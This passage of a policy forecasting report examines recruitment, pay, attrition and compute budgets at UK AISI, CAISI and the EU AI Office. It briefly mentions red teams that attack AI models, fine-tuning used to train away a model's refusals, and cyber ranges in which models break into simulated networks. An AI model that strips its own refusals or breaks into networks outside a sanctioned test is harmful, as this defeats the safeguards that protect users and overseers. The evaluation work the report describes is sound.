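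The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If five companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut the centre's income by a fifth. A company could threaten to move its releases abroad or oppose the next renewal, and the centre would know how much income it could lose.

Congress could reduce this pressure by collecting a revenue-based levy, sending it to the Treasury and funding the centre through ordinary appropriations. No company could then punish the centre by withholding payment, but the centre would again depend on Congress's annual budget decisions. The FDA's system is a compromise in which the agency may collect its fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum. For AI, any of these designs would need a statute, a collection system and probably a court case before it produced reliable income. The chance that either the American centre or the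 EU AI Office receives fees from frontier developers by the end of 2028 is probably below 10 per cent.

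## Forecasting recruitment and turnover

A larger budget adds staff only if suitable people apply, pass the checks and stay. On the most plausible reading, the October 2026 package gives UK AISI another £40 million a year from 2027-28. A researcher on £110,000 costs about £128,000 with pension contributions, so the extra money could pay for more than 300. But the institute added only about 60 technical staff in the 14 months to August 2025, its fastest period of growth.

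### The pay gap

Most technical offers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for prospective recruits. Ordinary civil service pay stops far below the top of that range, so the institute adds a "technical allowance" to the base salary. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The level below has the same base and a smaller allowance. This lets the institute almost double a specialist's pay without raising the base salary of other officials in the same grade.

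Recruits receive the allowance as part of their pay, but it doesn't count towards their pension. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 at the top level. It would be about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the full £145,000.

Senior leaders can earn more. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice offered £230,000 to £240,000 for someone to lead the institute jointly with its director. The institute's *Director AISI* notice offered £100,000 to £162,500. The chief research officer's advertised salary was therefore at least 40 per cent higher than the director's.

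Most American federal employees are paid on the General Schedule (GS), a 15-grade pay scale. The maximum GS-15 salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. NIST has its own performance-based pay system, but it advertised a CAISI post that December with the same maximum. IFP identifies two ways to pay senior researchers and team leaders more: NIST's special senior scientific and senior-level posts, and "excepted service" appointments, which fall outside the normal competitive rules. The senior posts could pay up to about $226,000 in 2025, which is still less than the lowest salary in Anthropic's visa filings.

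The table converts British pay at $1.35 to the pound. The best recent figure for a frontier company comes from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). The older figures for company pay are from Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Startups*, which drew on visa filings. The 2026 American range is from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026).

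| Employer | Annual amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical staff | $88,000 to $196,000 | 2026 | Salary and allowance |
| UK AISI, chief research officer | $311,000 to $324,000 | June 2026 | Salary |
| CAISI, research scientist | $121,785 to $197,200 | February 2026 | Salary |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | 2025 | Salary, lightly taxed |
| OpenAI, 29 technical staff | $200,000 to $530,000 | 2025 | Base salary only |
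| Anthropic, 14 technical staff | $300,000 to $690,000 | 2025 | Base salary only |
| OpenAI, average employee | $1.5 million | 2025 | Stock only |
| Anthropic, average employee | $1.28 million | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | Total compensation cost |

The average Anthropic employee costs the company $106,920 a month. Over a year, that is about 6.5 times the top pay on UK AISI's technical scale or at CAISI, and nearly 11 times the European maximum. The average includes sales and office staff as well as researchers, and it measures the cost to the company rather than money that employees can spend at once. But even without stock, someone on $300,000, the lowest Anthropic salary in the visa filings, would take a pay cut of about a third to join CAISI at the top of its range.

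The EU AI Office also offers little job security, since the contract agents it plans to hire in 2027 will start on one-year contracts. The 2025 salary range is the best available guide to their pay.

### Delays, clearances and eligibility

AI companies hire quickly. The specialists UK AISI wants are used to starting work a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Hiring at the EU AI Office took several months in 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The US federal government took about 100 days on average to fill a post in fiscal 2023.

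An invented example shows the cost of delay. Suppose a tenth of the remaining candidates accept another offer each month. After one month, 90 per cent are still available. After six months, the share is

0.9^6 = 53 per cent

An employer that cut its hiring process from six months to one would recruit about 70 per cent more people from the same applicants, without raising pay.

CAISI has tried to shorten its hiring process. One NIST notice used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual rating of applicants and veterans' preference. Under the same notice, recruits may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless they receive written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". A researcher with a secure job elsewhere might well decline those terms.

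Citizenship rules exclude many strong candidates regardless of pay. CAISSI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST. The OpenAI and Anthropic salaries in the visa filings went to foreign workers, so none of those 43 people could have joined CAISSI unless they had since become citizens. The EU AI Office normally requires EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Contract agents must also pass a general EU selection test. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small.

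Britain is more open to foreign staff. The AI Security Institute offers technical jobs to people of almost all nationalities and sponsors visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The Star reported that Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads one of its red teams, which attack AI models to find weaknesses.

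Security clearance still limits what foreign recruits can do. Britain's counter-terrorism check and its standard security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad can start on work that needs no clearance but may wait years to join a classified project. Forecasters should count cleared staff separately for tests that involve weapons or intelligence. Clearance can also delay citizens, as it did for the about 250 prospective recruits in CISA's queue.

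Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle to recruitment, one that salary tables don't show. Many employees of frontier companies own shares in the firms that a government centre would test. CAISI's recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, and American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Recruits can sell their shares or recuse themselves, but recusal makes little sense in a small centre that tests only a few companies.

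Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. The Star put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and a possible $900 billion by May 2026, a 225-fold increase. Had Hogarth kept his stake, its value would have grown by less than that, because new investment reduces the share that existing investors hold. Few potential recruits own so much, but the example shows why a higher salary may not be enough to attract people who would give up shares in AI companies.

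Anthropic's planned stock market listing could help governments recruit its employees. Employees who can sell their shares no longer have to stay to benefit from them, and some may become rich enough to accept a government salary. A forecaster should add many hires for this reason only after employees start moving into government.

### Two long vacancies in Brussels

The EU AI Office opened in June 2024 without a head of its AI safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Officials expected to announce both appointments that summer (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). The safety post stayed empty for about 18 months, until Matthieu Delescluse got the job (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy.

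The search for the lead scientific adviser took longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission probably had no AI scientist of the right standing, and that the AI Office would struggle to attract other researchers without one. The Commission then advertised the post in November and December 2024.

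The European Commission had received dozens of applications for lead scientific advisor at its AI Office but had not chosen anyone by May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post was still vacant that December. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment as the EU began enforcing key parts of the AI Act, which suggests a date around August 2026. If so, the search took about 20 months from the advertisement. Abate is a professor who studies how to prove that automated systems behave as intended.

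Pay does not fully explain this delay, since dozens of people applied. Nationality may have narrowed the field, because the Commission said it preferred a European. EU rules allow exceptions, but in 2023 the American economist Fiona Scott Morton withdrew from a senior Commission post after a political backlash, including criticism from the French president. Officials who remembered that episode had good reason to avoid even well-qualified non-European candidates.

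Officials also face pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities when hiring. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, described this to Transformer as an implicit political wish rather than a formal rule. It can still slow hiring for a small technical team, because officials may keep looking if three of the four best candidates are German.

The office's overall growth was slow too. In May 2024 the Commission planned a staff of 140 and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews. A year later it aimed to reach 140 by the end of 2025. It passed that number only by June 2026, so a net gain of about 80 people took roughly two years.

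### What has attracted people

UK AISI's founders designed it to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy, and Hogarth compared it to a start-up inside government. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can grant exceptions. In 2024 the Commission began a trial of "class approvals" with the institute. It sets the type of role and the method of assessment, and the institute can hire a small number of people within those limits.

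The institute still had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report how it used the exceptions. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the allowance and offer the method to other public bodies. This is better evidence than a general claim of agility because another government could copy the procedure.

Hiring well-known researchers early probably also helped. Petropoulos and Reddel report that the British and American institutes both made experience at frontier companies a performance target. Within three months, UK AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience between them. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, over a similar period. Adding up years of experience can make a few hires look like many, since ten people with five years each would reach 50, but the figure does show that low pay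 had not kept everyone away.

Many of these recruits wanted to influence what governments do. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, explained on the AI Security Institute website that safety seemed to be progressing too slowly compared with AI. Irving wanted to inform governments and help society coordinate. The institute also offers access to unreleased models, plenty of compute and opportunities to publish. The Star reported that many employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they expected to leave after a few years, so the appeal that attracts recruits may also lead to high turnover.

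Temporary arrangements can add expertise without a normal hire. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers, and the centre's Applied Systems team takes part in a national research fellowship with application rounds in February and August. These routes matter more while all the centre's teams have stopped ordinary hiring. Universities and non-profit groups can also lend people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Borrowing someone from another federal agency counts for less in a national forecast, because the lending agency loses that person.

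The EU has used outside experts on a larger scale. The 60 members of its Scientific Panel serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. The panel's rules allow at most three members from any one country. In October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models. Such experts can advise on a difficult case, but they cannot replace employees who run tests every week.

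### Hires and departures

Recruitment and turnover fit into a stock-and-flow model, in which staff are the stock, and hires and departures are the flows:

staff next year = staff this year × (1 − attrition) + hires

Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. For simplicity, the model assumes that new recruits do not leave in the year they arrive.

Suppose a body wants to grow from 100 technical staff to 200 in two years, with 20 per cent attrition and the same number of hires, H, each year. Of the original 100 people, 64 remain after two years. Of the first year's recruits, 80 per cent remain, and all of the second year's do:

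64 + 0.8H + H = 200

H = 136 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 76

The body therefore needs 76 hires a year, not 50. The table repeats the calculation at other rates.

| Annual attrition | Hires needed each year | Hires over two years | Hires that replace leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 63 | 126 | 25 |
| 20% | 76 | 152 | 51 |
| 35% | 96 | 192 | 91 |

At 35 per cent attrition, nearly half of all new recruits only replace people who have left. Recruits also need training, so the body's output grows more slowly than its headcount.

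Recruitment takes up existing employees' time. UK AISI's technical applicants go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. If the institute assessed ten applicants per hire, at nine staff hours per applicant, 76 hires would require 6,840 hours, or nearly four working years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Even a successful rapid expansion would overstretch them at first.

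Published headcounts do not show attrition. Suppose UK AISI grew from 90 technical staff in August 2025 to 110 in October 2026, which fits the minister's "over a hundred". It would have needed about 30 hires in those 14 months with 10 per cent annual attrition, or about 56 with 35 per cent. Although the headcount would be the same, the first case would suggest a recruitment problem and the second a retention problem.

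### Evidence on attrition

None of the three bodies publishes a regular attrition rate for its technical staff, so comparisons have to fill the gap. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. These rates imply annual attrition of about 11 to 20 per cent:

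1 − √0.80 = 11 per cent

1 − √0.64 = 20 per cent

Very high pay does not guarantee that people stay. Kabir notes that one researcher left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Attrition across the US federal government was about 6 per cent in fiscal 2023, before the dismissals of 2025. That rate is a poor guide to turnover among AI testers, who have far more outside offers than most civil servants.

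Fixed-term contracts provide another estimate of attrition. In a body of constant size, if everyone leaves after T years, annual attrition is 1 ÷ T. The CAISI notice described an appointment of up to four years, which implies at least 25 per cent attrition if nobody moves to a permanent post. The EU's six-year limit implies at least 17 per cent. Neither limit has much effect yet, because few people have been in these posts that long.

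The limit comes sooner in Britain, where the First Civil Service Commissioner told departments that initial approval for exceptions to open competition lasts up to two years (Stuart, 2024). The number of UK AISI staff on such appointments is not public. If 40 of 100 were, about 20 terms would end each year, and if half of those people left, their departures alone would add 10 percentage points to annual attrition. A forecaster would need to know how many of these appointments the institute renews.

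Leadership changes are easier to see. An earlier page on the AI Security Institute website listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. By the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. The careers page now lists Irving as a former chief scientist, and Leung became vice-chair in September. Beaumont's post was always temporary and Leung was promoted, so their moves do not show that the institute is losing its researchers. Losing a chief scientist who helped attract other people is more worrying.

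A reasonable central estimate for turnover among technical staff is 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 35 per cent. Fixed terms and low pay push the rate above that of the best frontier companies, though these bodies are still new, which keeps it down for now. In the United States, a forecaster should add a separate allowance for political removals.

### Forecasts for the end of 2027

If UK AISI starts 2027 with 110 technical staff and loses 20 per cent, 88 will remain. If attrition was the same in earlier years, it hired about 57 people a year at its fastest and has hired about 35 a year since August 2025. Hiring at those rates would bring it to 145 or 123 by December 2027. It would need 112 hires in one year, about twice its best pace, to reach the 200 in the British staffing question. The chance that it reports 200 is therefore about 5 per cent, despite the new money. Most of that chance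 comes from the possibility that "over a hundred" means far more than 110.

CAISI is more likely to be short of money than of applicants. It has an estimated 33 employees, and on IFP's cost assumptions, a flat $10 million would support only about 22. The centre could shrink to that size without layoffs if a third of its staff left and were not replaced. A $28 million appropriation would pay for about 62 employees. To reach that number in a year with 20 per cent attrition, the centre would have to hire about 36 people, more than its current staff. Since the money is likely to arrive late, 40 to 50 employees at the end of 2027 would be a good result even with the larger budget.

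The staffing forecast for the EU's two enforcement units depends mainly on how many of the 40 planned posts add to total staff. In autumn 2025 the office planned to hire 35 people, but it gained only about 20, or 57 per cent. If the same share holds for the 40 posts, the net gain will be 23, for a total of 95 staff by the end of 2027. A single earlier plan is weak evidence, so the forecast should range from about 80 to 110.

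### How much pay explains

Pay explains why most frontier researchers never apply to government, but much less of the difference in staffing between governments. CAISI and UK AISI offer nearly the same top salary, about $197,000 and $196,000, yet UK AISI has more than three times as many technical staff. Its budget is about six times as large, and it can hire foreigners.

The EU's lower salaries matter more, but less than the table suggests. A British researcher on £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000, or $120,000, after income tax and national insurance. An EU employee on $120,000 who pays little tax may take home nearly as much. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, which is consistent with the better pay there, but the biosecurity researcher Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way. The months of waiting, the smaller pool of eligible candidates and the one-year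 contracts probably explain at least as much of the EU's difficulty as pay does.

No plausible rise in public pay would close the gap with the companies. A 20 per cent increase at UK AISI would reduce the ratio between Anthropic's average cost per employee and the institute's top technical salary from about 6.6 to 5.5. The increase would cost £2.1 million a year for 100 people earning £105,000 on average. If it cut attrition from 20 to 15 per cent, the institute would keep five more people each year, at a cost of £420,000 each. Hiring faster and renewing fixed terms early would be cheaper, so a forecaster should give more weight to changes in those practices than to a modest pay rise.

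## Competition for AI specialists inside government

Oversight bodies compete for AI specialists with other parts of government as well as with AI companies. Governments also hire them for adoption, which means using AI in public services and defence or building up a national AI industry. An engineer who can test whether an AI agent will break into a network can also build an agent that answers taxpayers' questions.

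### One pool of candidates

AI adoption programmes can hire applicants an oversight body wanted, and can also remove its recruiting advantages. For example, a digital team can now use UK AISI's faster hiring method to recruit the same engineers.

The two kinds of work also compete for ministers' attention. In a memorandum to Parliament in May, DSIT (2026) listed 13 measures of its performance. They included business adoption of AI and the share of civil servants in digital jobs, but none concerned frontier AI safety, although UK AISI was then part of the department. Officials who must report progress on adoption have a reason to prioritise it.

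But adoption programmes can also help oversight. They bring in people who might never have considered government work, and some may later move to a testing body. *US Tech Force*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends "non-competitive eligibility" for people who finish a temporary federal job, which would let them take a permanent federal post without competing for it again. It also recommends that the personnel agency match recruits to agencies, so that agencies do not compete for the best ones. Matching would help oversight only if the officials in charge gave model testing a high priority.

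Some hiring routes already bring technologists into the relevant agencies. According to FedScoop, a recent group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists who serve a term in government, included three people at CISA and one at NIST. It is unclear whether the NIST fellow works on AI testing. Such routes can also close suddenly. The administration's dismissals in early 2025 included fellows from the same programme.

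### The United States

The largest American programme is the Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government* reported that Tech Force recruits would speed up the use of AI in government. They serve for two years, and OPM wanted 1,000 in the first cohort.

Tech Force had 10 people at work in May 2026, about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). It has added about 88 people a month since June, and at that pace it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027. CAISI had an estimated 30 technical staff, so Tech Force has about 17 engineers for each of them. The ratio would be about 42 if CAISI had only 12 technical staff, and about 13 if it had 40.

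Few of those engineers could do CAISI's work, however. Many are early in their careers, and the first two candidate lists were for software and data engineering, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). If one in ten could test frontier models, the Tech Force would employ 50 potential evaluators, and the ratio would fall from 17 to 1.7. One in ten is a guess, but some discount is necessary.

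Tech Force has struggled with the usual federal hiring rules. Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) described confusion among agencies' personnel staff about how those rules applied. A General Services Administration official said veterans' preference made recruitment difficult. CAISI had an advantage here because the direct-hire authority it used for at least one post bypasses that preference.

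The Defense Department is also trying to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems through an initiative called "War Force" (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). War Force is part of the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*), so a forecaster who adds the two together would count War Force recruits twice.

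The size of the department's central AI office, the CDAO, is harder to estimate because it has no public headcount. Its website says the chief's job is to speed up AI adoption across the department. In 2025 the office was losing people. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quoted a source who described an 80 per cent cut in contractors and staff turnover of nearly 60 per cent. An official told DefenseScoop that leaders and technical staff kept leaving. For a time, the office was therefore a possible source of recruits for CAISI as well as a competitor for them.

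Other large agencies have chief AI officers, whose teams are also difficult to count. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer set out to recruit 50 specialists in 2024 and had hired the first 10 by June (DHS, 2024). Their work included immigration services and countering fentanyl trafficking. A full team of 50 would have been larger than CAISI's estimated staff of 33.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade using AI and supercomputers, has by far the most money. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department requests $1.2 billion for the office that runs the mission, 43 times the $28 million request for CAISI. Most of the $1.2 billion would pay for supercomputers and related infrastructure, but 2 per cent of it would be enough to employ 69 people at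 IFP's figure of $350,000 each. The department has also awarded $320 million to develop the mission's platform and invited applications for another $294 million, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Most of that money comes from existing budgets, so some of it will probably pay researchers the laboratories already employ.

These programmes cannot be diverting many new recruits from CAISI at present, because NIST lists all six of the centre's teams as closed to hiring. The programmes could still attract CAISI's existing staff. ABC News reported departures from the centre but not where those people went.

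### The United Kingdom

In Britain, budgets are easier to compare than staff numbers. The 2025 Spending Review raised the Government Digital Service's day-to-day budget by £117.2 million in 2026-27, according to a DSIT memorandum. That increase was almost twice UK AISI's total planned budget of £60 million. The same memorandum shows the institute's research budget falling by £9 million, or 13 per cent. The earlier allocations showed a smaller cut of 9 per cent because they put the institute's 2025-26 budget at £66 million, before it rose to £69 million.

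Most of the £117.2 million pays for expanding basic digital infrastructure and running services that have finished development, work that has little to do with AI specialists. The public-sector AI projects whose investment budget rose by £38 million compete more directly for these specialists. If a third of that increase paid for specialists at £128,000 each, the cost of employing a UK AISI researcher on a £110,000 salary, it would fund about 100 people, roughly as many as the institute's technical staff.

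The Incubator for AI, a team within the Government Digital Service that builds AI tools for civil servants, probably competes most directly for the institute's engineers. In early 2024, ministers planned to expand it to about 70 people, but without a recent headcount it is unclear whether they did.

The Sovereign AI unit, which supports British AI companies, competes with UK AISI more for money and attention than for testers. Civil Service World reported that the unit would receive up to £500 million, or 25 per cent, of the £2 billion set aside for the government's AI plan, while UK AISI would receive 12 per cent. The unit's £49.8 million of ring-fenced money for 2026-27 is for financial investments rather than salaries.

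Britain's October 2026 package makes competition for staff more important. Under a flat budget, UK AISI could lose some applicants and still spend all its money. If it receives another £40 million a year from 2027-28, it will run short of good applicants before it runs short of money, and each engineer who joins the Incubator instead could leave an AISI post empty for longer.

### The European Union

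The EU AI Office both regulates and promotes AI. Of its 145 staff in July 2026, 38 were in the AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other 73 were advisers, managers or staff in the remaining four units, two of which promote robotics and innovation. If those four units were the same size, each would have about 18 people, and the two that promote robotics and innovation would together be about as large as the safety unit.

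According to the European Commission, applicants for policy, technical and legal roles use a single expression-of-interest form. Managers therefore have considerable influence over which unit gets a strong candidate. They could also move a specialist between innovation and safety, and a forecaster who tracks only the office's total headcount would miss the change.

### The adoption-to-oversight ratio

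The adoption-to-oversight ratio divides the staff or money for adoption by the staff or money for oversight.

| Measure | Adoption | Oversight | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US staff | 500 Tech Force engineers | 30 CAISI technical staff | 17 | Few of the engineers could test frontier models |
| US money requested for 2027 | $1,200 million for the Genesis office | $28 million for CAISI | 43 | Supercomputers take most of the larger sum |
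| UK money, 2026-27 | £117 million rise for the Government Digital Service | £60 million for UK AISI | 2.0 | Compares an increase with a total |
| UK staff | 70 at the Incubator for AI | 100 UK AISI technical staff | 0.7 | The 70 is a target from 2024 |
| EU staff | 36 in robotics and innovation | 38 in AI safety | 0.9 | Assumes four units of equal size |

These ratios measure different things, so they cannot show that competition is 24 times as strong in the United States as in Britain. They are more useful for tracking competition within one government over time. If the American staff ratio rose from 17 to 30, a forecaster should check whether the Tech Force had grown or CAISI had shrunk.

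### Coding job notices

Job notices can update these ratios between official headcounts. Both kinds of employer ask for the same skills, so a search for "machine learning" will not separate them. Six rules make the coding consistent:

1. Code the duties. Ignore the job title and the list of skills.
2. Code a job as oversight if most of its duties involve testing, investigating or constraining models that outside developers build.
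3. Code it as adoption if most of its duties involve building, buying or using AI for government, or supporting the AI industry. Testing a model before one's own agency uses it counts as adoption.
4. Code it as mixed if neither kind of work clearly dominates, and count half a post on each side.
5. If the notice gives no duties, use the stated purpose of the programme. If the programme has several purposes, code the notice as unclear and report it separately.
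6. Count open posts, not notices. A team that is not hiring counts as zero.

The table applies these rules to five real calls for staff.

| Call | Content | Code | Open posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, Frontier Assessment team, September 2026 | Tests American and foreign models, some of them before release | Oversight | 0 |
| CAISSI, Applied Systems team, September 2026 | Studies AI's effect on productivity and checks whether tests are valid | Mixed | 0 |
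| CAISI, call for AI experts, December 2025 | Seeks employees, guest researchers and non-profit partners to help deliver the AI Action Plan | Oversight | Not stated |
| War Force, summer 2026 | Seeks hundreds of engineers for defence | Adoption | At least 200 |
| EU AI Office, expression of interest | Seeks policy, technical and legal staff for the whole office | Unclear | Not stated |

The notices here total 2.5 for oversight and 1.5 for adoption, but none of the open posts are for oversight and at least 200 are for adoption. This difference is why the sixth rule matters most. A second coder might reasonably call the third row mixed, since the AI Action Plan also covers competition with other countries.

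Two people should therefore code each notice separately. Raw agreement overstates how reliable they are, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Suppose both coders label 50 per cent of notices adoption, 30 per cent oversight, 10 per cent mixed and 10 per cent unclear. They would agree by chance on 36 per cent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85 per cent:

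kappa = (0.85 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.77

That would be good enough to follow a trend. A much lower figure would mean that the rules needed rewriting.

### Would they have joined an oversight body?

No ratio or job notice shows what an adoption recruit would otherwise have done. Someone who joined the Tech Force might have gone to CAISSI, but might also have gone to a bank. The net effect on oversight depends on two unknown shares:

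change in oversight staff = adoption hires × (share who later move to oversight − share who would otherwise have joined it)

If 3 per cent of 500 Tech Force hires later moved into oversight and 2 per cent had been drawn away from it, oversight would gain five people. If the shares were reversed, it would lose five. The losses would come first, because the first recruits started around May 2026 and most gains would have to wait until their two-year terms end in 2028.

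The losses are limited, because an adoption programme cannot take more recruits from an oversight body than that body had posts to fill. While CAISSI is not hiring, its limit is close to zero. UK AISI could lose more, because it has recently hired about 35 technical people a year and will soon have money for many more. Until there is better evidence, it is reasonable to leave the American staffing forecast unchanged and lower the British one by two or three hires a year.

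There are few examples of people moving into oversight, and they are easy to misread. Chris Fall, who led CAISI for part of 2026, was an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, but he then spent nearly four years at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His appointment is therefore not a clear example of a move from adoption to oversight, and he resigned after a few months.

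Workforce totals do not measure this competition either. The Government Accountability Office counted about 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires across 22 federal agencies in 2025, DefenseScoop reported. To measure competition, a researcher would need records of where individuals applied, which offers they received and accepted, and where they worked over the next three or four years. The records would have to identify CAISI specifically, because a job at NIST could be in any of its laboratories. Exit interviews could add people's reasons for leaving.

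OPM already has a suitable group to follow. In June 2026, Kupor told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire. If OPM offered adoption jobs to a random half of such a list, comparing how many people from each half later worked in oversight would show the net effect of the offers. But one list would probably be too small. If 3 per cent of one half and 2 per cent of the other ended up in oversight, the difference would be about 27 people against 18, which could easily arise by chance. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 3,800 candidates in each half, or more than four such lists in total.

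Public career profiles would be a cheaper substitute. They would show many moves between agencies but not the offers people turned down, and they would miss many people in classified jobs.

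## Access to computing power and models

An evaluator who joins a government body still needs a model to test and compute to run it on. These are separate needs, since a testing body can have money for millions of queries but no right to query an unreleased model. They are easy to confuse because a company that sells the use of its model also supplies the compute.

### What evaluators need compute for

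The cheapest tests send questions or short tasks to a model through its developer's interface. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, tested seven models in about 1,000 runs each, at an estimated $50 to $500 per model. At the listed prices and token counts, the most expensive model would cost about $1,050 to test, so these estimates could be off by a factor of two.

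Newer models cost more to run. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, one set of tasks cost $3,272 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $44 on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Government testers mostly want to examine the newest models, so they usually pay near the top of that range.

Long agent tests cost more because the model works alone for hours and evaluators repeat every task. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a run at about $10, and the maximum below $60, when each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. A lower token limit saves money but can hide dangerous capabilities. About 8 per cent of the institute's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the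 length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete from about two hours to 14. An oversight body with too little compute may therefore greatly underestimate a model's capabilities.

The hardest agent tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A configuration error gave the models extra access at the start, which may have made the runs cheaper.

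Hosting an open-weight model means running it on chips that the government controls. This keeps questions about weapons away from outside companies, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might need 16 high-end Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost about $35,000 a month, even when idle. Buying access from a commercial host can be far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

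Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples. Evaluators use it to see what a model can do once someone has trained away its refusals, or to bring out a hidden ability. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect. A fine-tuning run that uses 64 chips for five days costs about $23,000, so ten variants cost about $230,000.

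Original safety research is the most expensive use because it can involve training models from scratch. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a modest model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost $42,000 at the assumed price of $3 an hour. A study that trained 30 such models to compare methods would cost about $1.3 million. The costs of smaller experiments also add up. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that assessing one new model design on a scientific benchmark takes 960 chip-hours, or about $2,900 at the same price.

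### The cost of a full test campaign

UK AISI has published enough detail to estimate the cost of testing one model's cyber capabilities. The number of attempts per task comes from its study of open-weight models, and the cost figures come from several models.

| Part | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 narrow cyber tasks, five attempts each | 480 | $10 | $4,800 |
| The Last Ones, an older range | 10 | $85 | $850 |
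| Zero Energy | 12 | $168 | $2,016 |
| All cyber tests | 502 | | $7,666 |

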